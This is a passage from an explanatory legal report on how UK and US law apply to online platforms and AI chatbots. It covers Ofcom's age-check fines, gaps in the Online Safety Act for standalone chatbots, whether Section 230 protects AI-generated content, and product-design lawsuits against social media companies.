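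The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The fixed sum, which is the limit for small companies, is 72 times the one in the 2017 law. Ofcom can also ask a court for what it calls business disruption measures, which are orders that make payment firms or advertisers withdraw from a site or internet providers block it.

### Fines, and who changed their sites

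By the end of January 2026, six months after the main deadline, 77 of the 100 most popular dedicated pornography services had age checks, seven had blocked British users, and 16 had done neither, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Industry Bulletin March 2026* (2026).

Ofcom fines companies separately for lacking age checks and for ignoring its requests for information. The table shows only the age-check fines for seven companies. The figures come from Ofcom's notices, from Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026), which identifies Xgroovy, and from Digital Watch's *UK’s Ofcom fines adult website over missing age checks*, which covers Youngtek.

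| Company | Fine | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|
| 8579 LLC | £1,350,000 | Still had no adequate checks when fined in February 2026; faced £1,000 a day for up to 100 days |
| AVS Group | £1,000,000 | Added checks on all 18 sites after the fine |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | Added checks |
| Xgroovy | £700,000 | Added checks |
| Provider of fapello.com | £600,000 | Blocked British users |
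| Youngtek Solutions | £500,000 | Lacked adequate checks on four sites for about two months in 2025 |
| Itai Tech | £50,000 | Blocked British users |

Together these fines come to £5 million. The largest is less than a tenth of the £18 million that the Act allows, mostly because Ofcom scales fines to the size of the business. In June 2026 Ofcom fined First Time Videos only £80,000, explaining that it had taken the company's turnover into account. Companies that comply quickly may avoid a fine. Score Internet Group missed the January 2025 deadline, but National Law Review reports that Ofcom closed the case without a penalty after the company added effective checks.

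The sites usually changed whether or not their owners paid the fines. AVS already had an age check when Ofcom fined it, but Ofcom did not consider the check highly effective and gave the company 72 hours to replace it. AVS then added acceptable checks but had still not paid by the deadline, and Ofcom was considering how to recover the money, according to its *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*. Itai Tech did pay. In February 2026, Figueiredo's *Porn platforms’ UK age-check fines spotlight questions over Ofcom’s transparency* found little public information on whether other companies had paid or whether Ofcom was ready to go further.

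Kick Online Entertainment is also the name of the company that ignored a Texas court over Motherless.com. In Britain the company added age checks by the end of 2025, though Ofcom fined it £30,000 for not answering questions. The threat of a nationwide block or a growing fine may explain why the company responded differently in Britain, but one company is weak evidence for either explanation.

Pornhub started checking ages in Britain in July 2025, then announced that from February 2, 2026, it would admit British users only if they had already proved their age. Its owner, Aylo, had complied more visibly than any other company, but in September 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether it had met its duty to keep children away from pornography.

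### Companies that reject Ofcom's authority

4chan, an American message board, disputes that British law applies to it. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in 2025 for failing to answer requests for information. According to an early 2026 news report, *Porn site fined £800,000 for not rolling out age checks*, 4chan's lawyer expected a further fine of £520,000 and had said the company would not pay. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that Ofcom's demands violated their rights under the US Constitution.

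The Act clearly claims authority over foreign services that have enough British users, but fines against them can be hard to collect. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines, so a company with no staff, property or bank account in Britain can leave one unpaid. It still depends on British internet providers to reach its British users, and on advertisers and payment companies for income. The powers over those intermediaries, which the drafters of the 2017 law also thought necessary, therefore matter more than the size of the fine. But blocking a message board also cuts adults off from its lawful discussions.

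### Which chatbots the 2023 Act covers

The Act barely mentions chatbots, and Parliament passed it less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Ofcom explained in an open letter on November 8, 2024 that the Act's existing categories already covered some AI services. The letter came after an American teenager had died after forming a close attachment to a chatbot, and after users of one service had made chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Under Ofcom's reading, a service that lets users make chatbots and share them with other users is a user-to-user service, and what those chatbots write counts as user-generated content. An AI tool that searches more than one website or database is a search service. The provider of a tool that generates pornographic images must check users' ages.

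Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025) lists three conditions that a chatbot must meet to fall outside the Act: its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another, it does not search several websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

A company that runs a companion app has no duty under the Act to assess whether the app encourages suicide if the company writes the characters itself, the answers come only from an AI model, and the app sends no pornographic pictures, video or audio. This holds even if most of the app's users are 14. If the company adds a feed where users publish their favourite conversations, the Act covers the feed because other people can see it. The legal difference depends on sharing and searching, neither of which makes the private conversation more dangerous. The app without the feed is arguably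 riskier, since no other user will see a harmful answer and report it.

It is not always clear whether the Act covers a chatbot. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by the London law firm Taylor Wessing, questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider itself controls triggers the safety duties, even on a service that the Act otherwise covers. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records a debate in which the chair of the Commons technology committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence about whether the Act covers generative AI at all. The gap also affected enforcement in early 2026, when Ofcom investigated the social network X over its chatbot Grok but not the company behind the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

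The duties on pornography also cover only images, video and audio, not material that consists only of words. Parliament had reason to exclude text, since including it would have meant age checks for written fiction. So a chatbot that writes a sexual story for a fourteen-year-old does not trigger Britain's pornography duties. At most, a service that the Act already covers for another reason might have to treat the story as some other kind of harm to children.

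### The companion case

Ofcom has nonetheless used the pornography rules against AI services. Itai Tech ran a nudification tool, which makes fake sexual images from photographs of real people. Ofcom fined the company £50,000, which it paid, for failing to keep children out, not for what the tool did to the people in the photographs.

On January 15, 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, whose service joi.com lets users chat with AI characters. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Novi allegedly failed to use highly effective age checks to keep children from encountering pornography. Ofcom is also examining whether the company properly assessed whether children could use the service. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s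 compliance* (2026) lists the case as open.

If Ofcom finds a breach, companion services with pornographic images will have a clear reason to check ages. But the decision would do little about emotional dependence or bad advice on self-harm, the dangers that prompted the 2024 letter, because a company could remove the images and still offer the companion.

### Parliament's choice in 2026

In early 2026 the government proposed to close the gap through the Crime and Policing Bill, a large bill on unrelated matters such as antisocial behaviour. It asked for a power to create new duties for chatbots later, rather than setting them out in the bill. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, objected in the House of Lords on March 18 that this "very broad power is not matched by substance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

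Kidron's own amendments, which the Lords approved that day, would have made it a crime to develop or supply certain dangerous chatbots. The law firm RPC describes the terms in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). For adult users, the offence would have covered only content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it would also have covered the Act's categories of content harmful to children, including pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Companies would also have had to assess and address the risks before releasing a chatbot in the UK. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

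Like the American approach of 1996, this proposal would have imposed criminal penalties on companies that exposed children to harmful material. The government preferred regulation by Ofcom, through risk assessments and fines. A criminal offence would have applied directly to chatbots that the 2023 Act does not cover, without the need for further regulations. But a chatbot can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question, and prosecutors would have had to show which failures were criminal and which were bad luck. A regulator can order a company to improve its testing without first proving a crime.

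The House of Commons did not accept the amendments. On April 16 the government offered the Lords a compromise, promising to report on its progress by the end of the year. Kidron called it "process not action". Lord Hanson, the minister, replied that both sides shared the aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to reach it, as Parallel Parliament reports. The Lords voted 121 to 115 not to insist on the offences, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

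The result is section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since the Act became law at the end of April. It lets the secretary of state amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit the listed offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, "no matter what proportion" of its content is AI-generated, so the regulations can cover services that don't involve sharing or searching. The regulations may impose the existing duties concerning illegal content, cover foreign companies with links to the UK, and give Ofcom power to investigate and fine. Both Houses must approve them.

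Kidron had also complained that the planned regulations would not cover enforcement or redress. The Act partly addresses this by allowing regulations to include Ofcom's fines and a duty to handle complaints. Her main objection still applies, because the Act does not require the government to do any of this. The only fixed obligation, in section 249, is to lay a progress report before Parliament by December 31, 2026, unless ministers have already laid draft regulations.

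Regulations under section 248 can cover only illegal content. Encouraging suicide and possessing sexual images of children are both crimes in Britain, so the regulations could require chatbot companies to guard against them. But most pornography is legal, as is much other material that could harm a child. The regulations could therefore fail to stop a standalone companion chatbot from conducting a sexual role play in text with a minor, if nothing in the conversation was illegal.

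A second power, section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 (reproduced in *Part 3 Online safety etc*), could reach that case. It lets ministers require internet companies to prevent or restrict children's access to particular services or features. It covers any risk of harm, including harm from content, and lets ministers set the age limit. Ministers could use it to impose anything from a minimum age for companion apps to a daily time limit. It does not mention chatbots, though, and the ministers who drafted it were mainly concerned with social media. They had to act on it after a public consultation, which drew more than 116,000 responses. In June 2026 the technology secretary announced a package of measures, including a ban on social media companies serving children, in a letter to Ofcom (Kendall 2026, *June progress statement*).

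The power in section 70, like the one in section 248, is already in force, but neither requires chatbot companies to do anything until ministers make regulations. On November 24, 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that a larger share of children than adults were using chatbots, and that both groups used them for companionship. Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, the same day.

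The government began consulting on the section 248 regulations on December 8. The consultation, announced in the culture department's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026), covers which services the rules should apply to and what they should require. Services under consideration include image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and ministers plan to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Until the regulations take effect, the standalone chatbot that Ofcom described in December 2025 remains outside the Act.

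## Whether Section 230 covers what an AI system writes

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates what users share with one another, so a chatbot that talks to one person in private can escape its duties. Section 230, an American law, also concerns what other people post, but it gives online services immunity, so companies want it to cover them. If a chatbot's answers count as somebody else's words, Section 230 will usually defeat a libel suit against the company that runs it. If they count as the company's own words, the company faces the same liability as a newspaper that printed them. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that courts had yet to face much of this question, though trial judges have answered parts of it.

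### Three conditions

A company that invokes the main paragraph of Section 230, (c)(1), must meet three conditions. It must provide or use an interactive computer service, the lawsuit must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and a different information content provider must have supplied that information.

Chatbot companies easily meet the condition about computer services, because many people reach their models through the companies' servers.

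Whether a lawsuit treats a company as a publisher depends on which duty the plaintiff says it broke. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty would require the company to monitor what others post. In December 2025, by contrast, an Illinois appeals court let the parents of an injured baby sue Care.com, which matches families with nannies, over the site's own promises about background checks. Care.com could keep those promises without moderating anything nannies wrote, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*.

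A libel suit over a chatbot's answer plainly treats the company as a publisher or speaker. Suits over injuries to users, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, are mostly about the chatbot's design. When a suit is over the words themselves, the dispute is therefore about who supplied them.

### How the immunity became so broad

In April 1995, days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The messages told buyers to call Ken at a Seattle number, which belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes, including death threats. AOL removed the first message after he complained, but new ones appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly.

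Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor of the messages, like CompuServe in *Cubby*, and had to act once it knew about the libel. He did not claim that AOL had written them. Congress could have reversed *Stratton Oakmont* and left the rule for distributors in place.

The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, ruled against Zeran in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects distributors too. He also thought that if services became liable after a complaint, anyone who disliked a message could complain about it, and a service with thousands of complaints would find it easier to delete messages than to investigate them.

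Most courts adopted this reading, and a service can now usually leave a libel online legally after the victim has complained. Goldman's roundup includes a California case from July 2025 that a website won after refusing to take down posts, even though, according to the plaintiffs, the user who wrote them had agreed to remove them. If the same rule covered chatbots, a company could learn that its model kept generating false claims that a man had committed a crime and legally do nothing.

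### The limit set in *Roommates.com*

The best-known limit on the immunity comes from a lawsuit against Roommates.com, a website that matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before they could use the site, people had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and choose what they would accept in a roommate. Housing groups sued, claiming that these requirements were illegal discrimination. The site also gave subscribers a blank box for additional comments, where some wrote discriminatory things.

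In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 immunity covered the site's comments box but not its compulsory questions, users' answers to them, or the search system that used those answers to hide listings. Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion set out what is now called the material contribution test. A site shares responsibility for content if it contributes "materially" to what allegedly makes that content illegal, but not if it merely helps to produce the content. Kozinski wrote that a site keeps its immunity if it corrects a user's spelling, but loses it if it deletes "not" from "did not steal the artwork," making the sentence libelous.

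Kozinski added that judges should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, because otherwise websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Section 230's authors, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, have both said he got this right, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). (Roommates.com eventually won its case for another reason. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws do not govern whom people choose to live with.)

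Courts differ on how much a company can help create content before it loses Section 230's protection. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, let a federal suit proceed against EZ Lynk, whose app store offered software that disables emission controls on cars. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had recruited the software's developers and worked with them. Goldman objects that every app store works with its developers. He has a point, since nobody alleged that EZ Lynk wrote the software.

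### Whose words a chatbot's answer contains

The simplest argument against immunity for chatbots is that the model composes the answer. The user types a question, and a system the company built and runs produces a sentence that may never have existed before. A company loses Section 230's protection for content it is partly responsible for creating, even if the user contributed too.

Cox told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, as the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) reports in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Wyden agreed with him that year. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, so the 1996 wording matters more than these interviews. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that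 a machine that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content, but his remark was not a ruling.

The argument for immunity usually starts with the user's prompt. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool's output depends on what the user enters, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Courts have often protected ordinary software on that reasoning. xAI has also put some of the blame on users. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, the company sued a man in July 2026 who had allegedly used its chatbot Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while it faced suits that blamed xAI for what Grok makes.

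The argument for Section 230 protection is convincing when the user supplies the unlawful content. If someone types a false accusation and asks for it in the style of a press release, the model adds only the style. The argument is much weaker when someone asks an innocent question and the model responds with a libelous statement.

Another argument for immunity is that a language model chooses each word according to patterns in its training text, which other people wrote, so it may only be rearranging their words. *Defamation by chatbot*, a Daily Journal article for lawyers, rejects this argument, citing the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have encountered and are still liable for libel. Section 230 protects a service that passes on someone else's information, but when a false claim appears nowhere in the training text, other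 people supplied only the words used to make it.

Brown also raises the possibility that the chatbot is itself a separate information content provider. The statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", which does not obviously include software. Volokh objects that the victim would then have nobody to sue, because the company would be immune and the chatbot has no money.

When a model writes an answer from scratch, the case against Section 230 immunity is stronger than the case for it. But calling a text "generated" does not decide whether immunity applies, because under *Roommates.com* a court must determine who added the unlawful part.

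### AI that edits advertisements

In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal trial judge in northern California held that X kept its Section 230 immunity when it used generative AI to moderate content. The ruling gives little help to a company whose chatbot writes the content in dispute, because the content in *Ryan* came from users.

The closest rulings concern fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a prominent businessman sued over ads in which scammers impersonated him to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's software determined what the finished ads looked like. Judge P. Casey Pitts found a factual dispute about Meta's role and refused to dismiss the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*.

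Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same court, went further on March 24, 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers bought ads in which well-known financiers appeared to offer stock tips. People who clicked joined WhatsApp groups, where the scammers talked them into buying a Chinese penny stock that became almost worthless. The victims alleged that the scammers used three of Meta's advertising tools. One chose the layout and placement that Meta expected to perform best, another mixed and matched the advertiser's pictures and text, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to create new text and images. In their complaint, the victims counted at least 86 versions of the ads featuring one financier.

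The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on a law blog, reprints much of the order. Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool also produced lines he had not asked for, including a promise of steady weekly income from a proven system. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the offending content. Seeborg answered that the tool would not have written such lines without the scammers' inspiration, but that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

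On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in the Northern District of California. Financial professionals whose likenesses appeared in scam ads had sued Meta for promoting them through its algorithms, but they had not alleged that Meta's AI wrote the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and to claim falsely that the plaintiffs endorsed the stocks. Both suits were against Meta over the same type of scam, and the outcome depended on who had written the false statements.

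*Bouck* is still modest evidence. Seeborg was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the Reuters experiment shows what the tool can do but not which of the 86 ads it wrote. Other judges need not follow him. Baran and colleagues nonetheless think the word "creation" could increase companies' liability, because a company that helps an advertiser deceive people is normally liable only if it knew about the deception, while the creator of a false ad can be liable without intending to deceive.

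The victims still lost. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the case under a 1998 law that bars state-law class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of certain securities. Meta had argued that if its AI helped write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements and so fell under that law. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes this as a familiar pattern, in which the argument that defeats a Section 230 defense also defeats the underlying claim. Two more penny-stock suits against Meta failed for the same reason in July. A higher court may therefore never review what Seeborg held about AI.

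### Algorithms that recommend

Chatbot companies may also feel the effects of an older dispute over whether Section 230 covers algorithms that choose which posts each user sees. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but sent the case back without deciding it.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, let a mother's claims against TikTok proceed. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video about the "Blackout Challenge", a dangerous stunt, to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. About eight weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had written in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself by deciding how to compile a feed of other people's posts. Drawing on *Moody*, the Third Circuit concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does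 not cover.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist had murdered the plaintiff's father, a pastor, in his Charleston church, and she blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the killer. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. A New York appeals court ruled similarly in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from a racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. That court warned that the opposite rule would expose platforms to nearly unlimited liability for other people's content, according to *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

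*Anderson* has some logic, since platforms had told the Supreme Court that their feeds were their own expression. But Section 230 says that a service is not to be treated as the publisher of other people's words, and publishers choose what to print. If choosing a post made it the service's own speech, Prodigy would have had little protection for the messages it left up.

*Anderson* could hurt a chatbot company more than *M.P.* could help it. A court that follows *Anderson* and treats a platform's selection of existing videos as the platform's own speech would almost certainly treat new sentences the same way. But even if a court follows *M.P.* and protects selection, it could still hold that writing is different, because every harmful word in *M.P.* came from a user.

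A company that loses Section 230 protection because an AI system's output is the company's own speech can argue that the First Amendment protects that speech, which may partly make up for the loss. The second part of Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* warns companies not to count on this. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that restricts algorithm-driven feeds for minors.

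### A quotation, a summary and an invention

Suppose a neighbourhood forum adds a chatbot that answers questions using its members' posts. Somebody asks about a plumber named Reed, who dislikes the answer and sues the forum for libel.

The chatbot might quote a post: "Maria wrote, 'Reed took my $400 deposit and never came back.'" The accusation is false, but the forum has a strong defence because Maria did write it. In October 2025 an Illinois judge likewise held that Google was not the publisher of articles that its search engine found about a man. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor cited in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), says that immunity often survives when AI pulls out quotations and snippets. In the Third Circuit, Reed could still argue under *Anderson* that choosing this post out of hundreds was the forum's own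 speech. He would also have a better case if the quotation was wrong. A language model can garble even a sentence it is supposed to copy, and if Maria had written "$40" or "came back late", the harmful part would have come from the model.

It is harder to tell whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's summaries. Suppose the chatbot reads 40 posts and reports that "several customers say Reed keeps deposits". If three people had falsely posted that, the summary only passes on their claims. The nearest comparison may be Yelp's star ratings, which the Ninth Circuit has treated as an average of users' opinions rather than Yelp's own view. But in September 2025 a California judge refused to treat a "Badge of Excellence" on the travel site Viator the same way, because the badge allegedly reflected Viator's own evaluation of a tour.

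If Reed's customers had complained only that he was late and the chatbot had written that he "cheats his customers", it would have changed their meaning, much as deleting the word "not" would. Crowell & Moring lists summaries of user reviews among the outputs that courts may treat as new content. A judge would have to compare the summary with all 40 posts, which is difficult on a motion to dismiss.

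Finally, the chatbot might write that Reed was convicted of fraud in 2019 when no post says so. Nobody else provided that information, so (c)(1) should not apply. Nor does (c)(2) help the forum, because it protects decisions to restrict material. If the forum rents its model from an AI company, though, it could try to argue that the AI company was the other information content provider. If that argument succeeded, Reed would have to sue the AI company, which could not make the same argument.

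An AI company could still win a libel suit without Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against him. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary libel law. The judge found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken its output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

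### Control and authorship

AI companies shape what their models write by training them on people's ratings of their answers, giving them instructions that users usually do not see, and filtering their output. The law professor Jess Miers, whom Brown interviewed, sees this control as a reason to treat developers as part-authors. Crowell & Moring advises platforms that want the best claim to immunity to avoid prompts and default settings that steer the output based on its content.

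Taken literally, this is advice not to tell a chatbot to refuse a fourteen-year-old who asks for a sexual story. The problem resembles the one *Stratton Oakmont* created in 1995, which the Ninth Circuit has described as a "perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content". Congress passed Section 230 to remove that incentive.

Companies would again have an incentive to control their models less only if immunity depended on how much control they exercise. If courts deny immunity for everything a model writes, a company gains nothing by steering it less, and careful steering should mean fewer lawsuits. If courts protect everything a model writes, companies also have no reason to hold back. A bad rule would treat the output of a loosely supervised model as neutral and the output of a closely supervised one as the company's own.

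The material-contribution test can avoid that result. An instruction to refuse sexual role play with minors does not contribute to the illegality of an answer the system gives anyway, but an instruction never to break character, whatever the user asks, might contribute to it.

A passage in *Bouck* about fraud, not Section 230, more closely resembles *Stratton Oakmont*. Meta's software had reviewed the scam ads before they ran, and Seeborg thought the ads so ridiculous that a jury could infer from this review that Meta knew they were fraudulent. He called Meta's reply that the review was automated "confounding". In her blog post *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet objects that this punishes Meta for having automated review rather than none. The objection also applies to AI companies that scan conversations for signs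 of danger, because each scan could become evidence of what the company knew. However, Seeborg limited his reasoning to ads that were fraudulent on their face, and noted that routine review will often not prove knowledge.

### Exceptions to the shield

Congress has added only one substantial exception to Section 230. Backpage, a classified-ads website, carried many ads for prostitution, some offering children. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked a suit by young women who said traffickers had advertised them on the site when they were minors. Congress responded in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The act allowed certain federal civil suits and state prosecutions against websites over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

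Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime in only one case in nearly three years. They could already bring other charges, such as racketeering and money laundering, and had seized Backpage days before the president signed FOSTA. The law still changed what websites allowed. Craigslist shut its personal ads within days of the final vote in Congress because it did not want to risk the rest of its business.

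Courts have also read FOSTA's exception for civil suits narrowly, and some plaintiffs have a better chance without relying on it. In September 2025 a federal judge in California let a woman sue Pornhub's owner over sexual videos of her as a child. Her complaint alleged that the company had reviewed, tagged and categorised the videos and had tools that encouraged crime. The judge found these allegations sufficient to treat the company as partly responsible for developing the content, so the woman did not need FOSTA's exception to overcome Section 230.

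Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much wider exception in June 2023. Their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed most of the immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service using or providing generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill singled out a technology rather than a type of harm, as FOSTA had. The bill would probably change little when a chatbot invents an accusation, since Section 230 is unlikely to protect the company now. It would matter more for faithful summaries, lightly edited ads and services that use AI to decide which posts to leave up. Brown calls a blanket exclusion a mistake for this reason, and fears smaller companies would withdraw useful tools. Miers thinks AI will eventually need an immunity of its own.

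### No immediate appeal

Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, TikTok and other companies of designing social media to addict children. The trial judge held that Section 230 blocked some of the claims against Meta and let others continue. Meta appealed at once, and TikTok joined it. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals.

A party normally gets one appeal, after the trial court has finished with the case. The privacy group EPIC explains that parties could otherwise prolong a case indefinitely by appealing each ruling. One exception covers a right not to face trial, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. Government officials have such a right in some suits over their official acts. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 offers only a defence to liability, which a court can enforce after a trial by reversing the judgment.

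Meta's best textual argument for immunity from suit was a sentence in Section 230 that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen noted that the sentence was missing from the House version of August 1995. The negotiators who added it said they had made only "minor modifications", and she doubted they would have described an immunity from suit that way. This is weak evidence, because the same negotiators also dropped the clause that would have kept the Federal Communications Commission from regulating the internet, which was not a minor change. Her more persuasive point was that Congress has written "immune from suit" into other statutes but not into Section 230.

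Techdirt argues that early dismissal was the whole value of Section 230, because a website will delete a user's post rather than pay for years of litigation. Sophia Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, makes the same point in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* and adds that small services will suffer more than Meta. The legal costs are real, but Techdirt overstates the change. A trial judge can still dismiss a suit at the start, and a defendant who loses that motion can ask the judge for permission to appeal early, though the judge refused Meta's request in some of these cases. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and Utah among other states, has followed the same rule since 2016.

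The ruling may burden AI companies more than ordinary websites. Whether a user or a model supplied the unlawful part of a text is often a question of fact, and factual questions like this led courts to refuse Meta's first requests to dismiss *Forrest* and *Bouck*. A chatbot company that also lost its motion to dismiss would have to hand over evidence about how its system works, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court decided whether Section 230 protected it.

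## Lawsuits that treat a chatbot as a defective product

Section 230 stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's words, but they can still treat a company as a manufacturer. Since 2021, many plaintiffs have therefore tried to base their suits on how a company built its app, as a driver might sue over faulty brakes, rather than on what anyone wrote there. Families and state attorneys general now bring such claims against chatbot companies.

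### The speed filter

The strategy first succeeded on appeal in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The photo-sharing app Snapchat had a "speed filter" that let users display their current speed on a picture or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin drove at more than 120 miles an hour, and one of them opened the app to record their speed shortly before the car hit a tree, killing all three. The parents of two of them sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew people were crashing.

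A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. The parents wanted to enforce a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which is separate from a publisher's duties. Snap could have met that duty by removing the filter, without deleting or editing any user's messages. The claim also did not depend on information from anyone else, because Snap had made both the filter and the reward system.

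The court in *Lemmon* could separate the design from the content more easily than courts can in most later cases, because the crash would have been just as deadly if nobody had ever seen the picture.

### Endless feeds

The thousands of suits that accuse social media companies of addicting children test how broadly *Lemmon* applies. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled on the disputed features one at a time. She let the plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 blocked claims over endless feeds, because choosing how much of other people's material to show is part of publishing it.

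The highest court in Massachusetts disagreed with her about feeds in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The state's attorney general had sued over Instagram, which had more than 300,000 daily users aged 13 to 17 in Massachusetts alone. The state challenged four features:

- frequent notifications, with about forty types switched on by default
- a feed that never ends and videos that start by themselves
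- posts that vanish, such as "stories" that last 24 hours
- rewards that arrive unpredictably, including a deliberate delay before a refreshed feed appears, which the state compared to a slot machine

The court held on April 10, 2026 that Section 230 did not bar the suit at this early stage. In its view, the law protects a service from liability for harm that stems from what users post, but the state blamed Meta for its own conduct, including a design that exploited children's weaknesses and false assurances that Instagram was safe. In a claim about age checks, the state alleged that Meta told the public it kept out children under 13 while knowing that hundreds of thousands of them had accounts.

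The ruling separates what a service publishes from how the service presents it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, complains in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that this distinction allowed the court to uphold every claim. He has a point about feeds, since newspaper editors also decide how to present stories, and an endless feed without content wouldn't addict anyone. The claim about Meta's assurances is much safer, because Meta wrote those itself.

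Juries had already begun to accept the theory. TikTok and Snap settled before the first trial in California, the Associated Press reported in *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). Meta and YouTube went to trial, and in March 2026 the jury held them liable for addictive features that had damaged a young user's mental health, according to Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). That month, a New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in a case about sexual predators who reached children through its apps.

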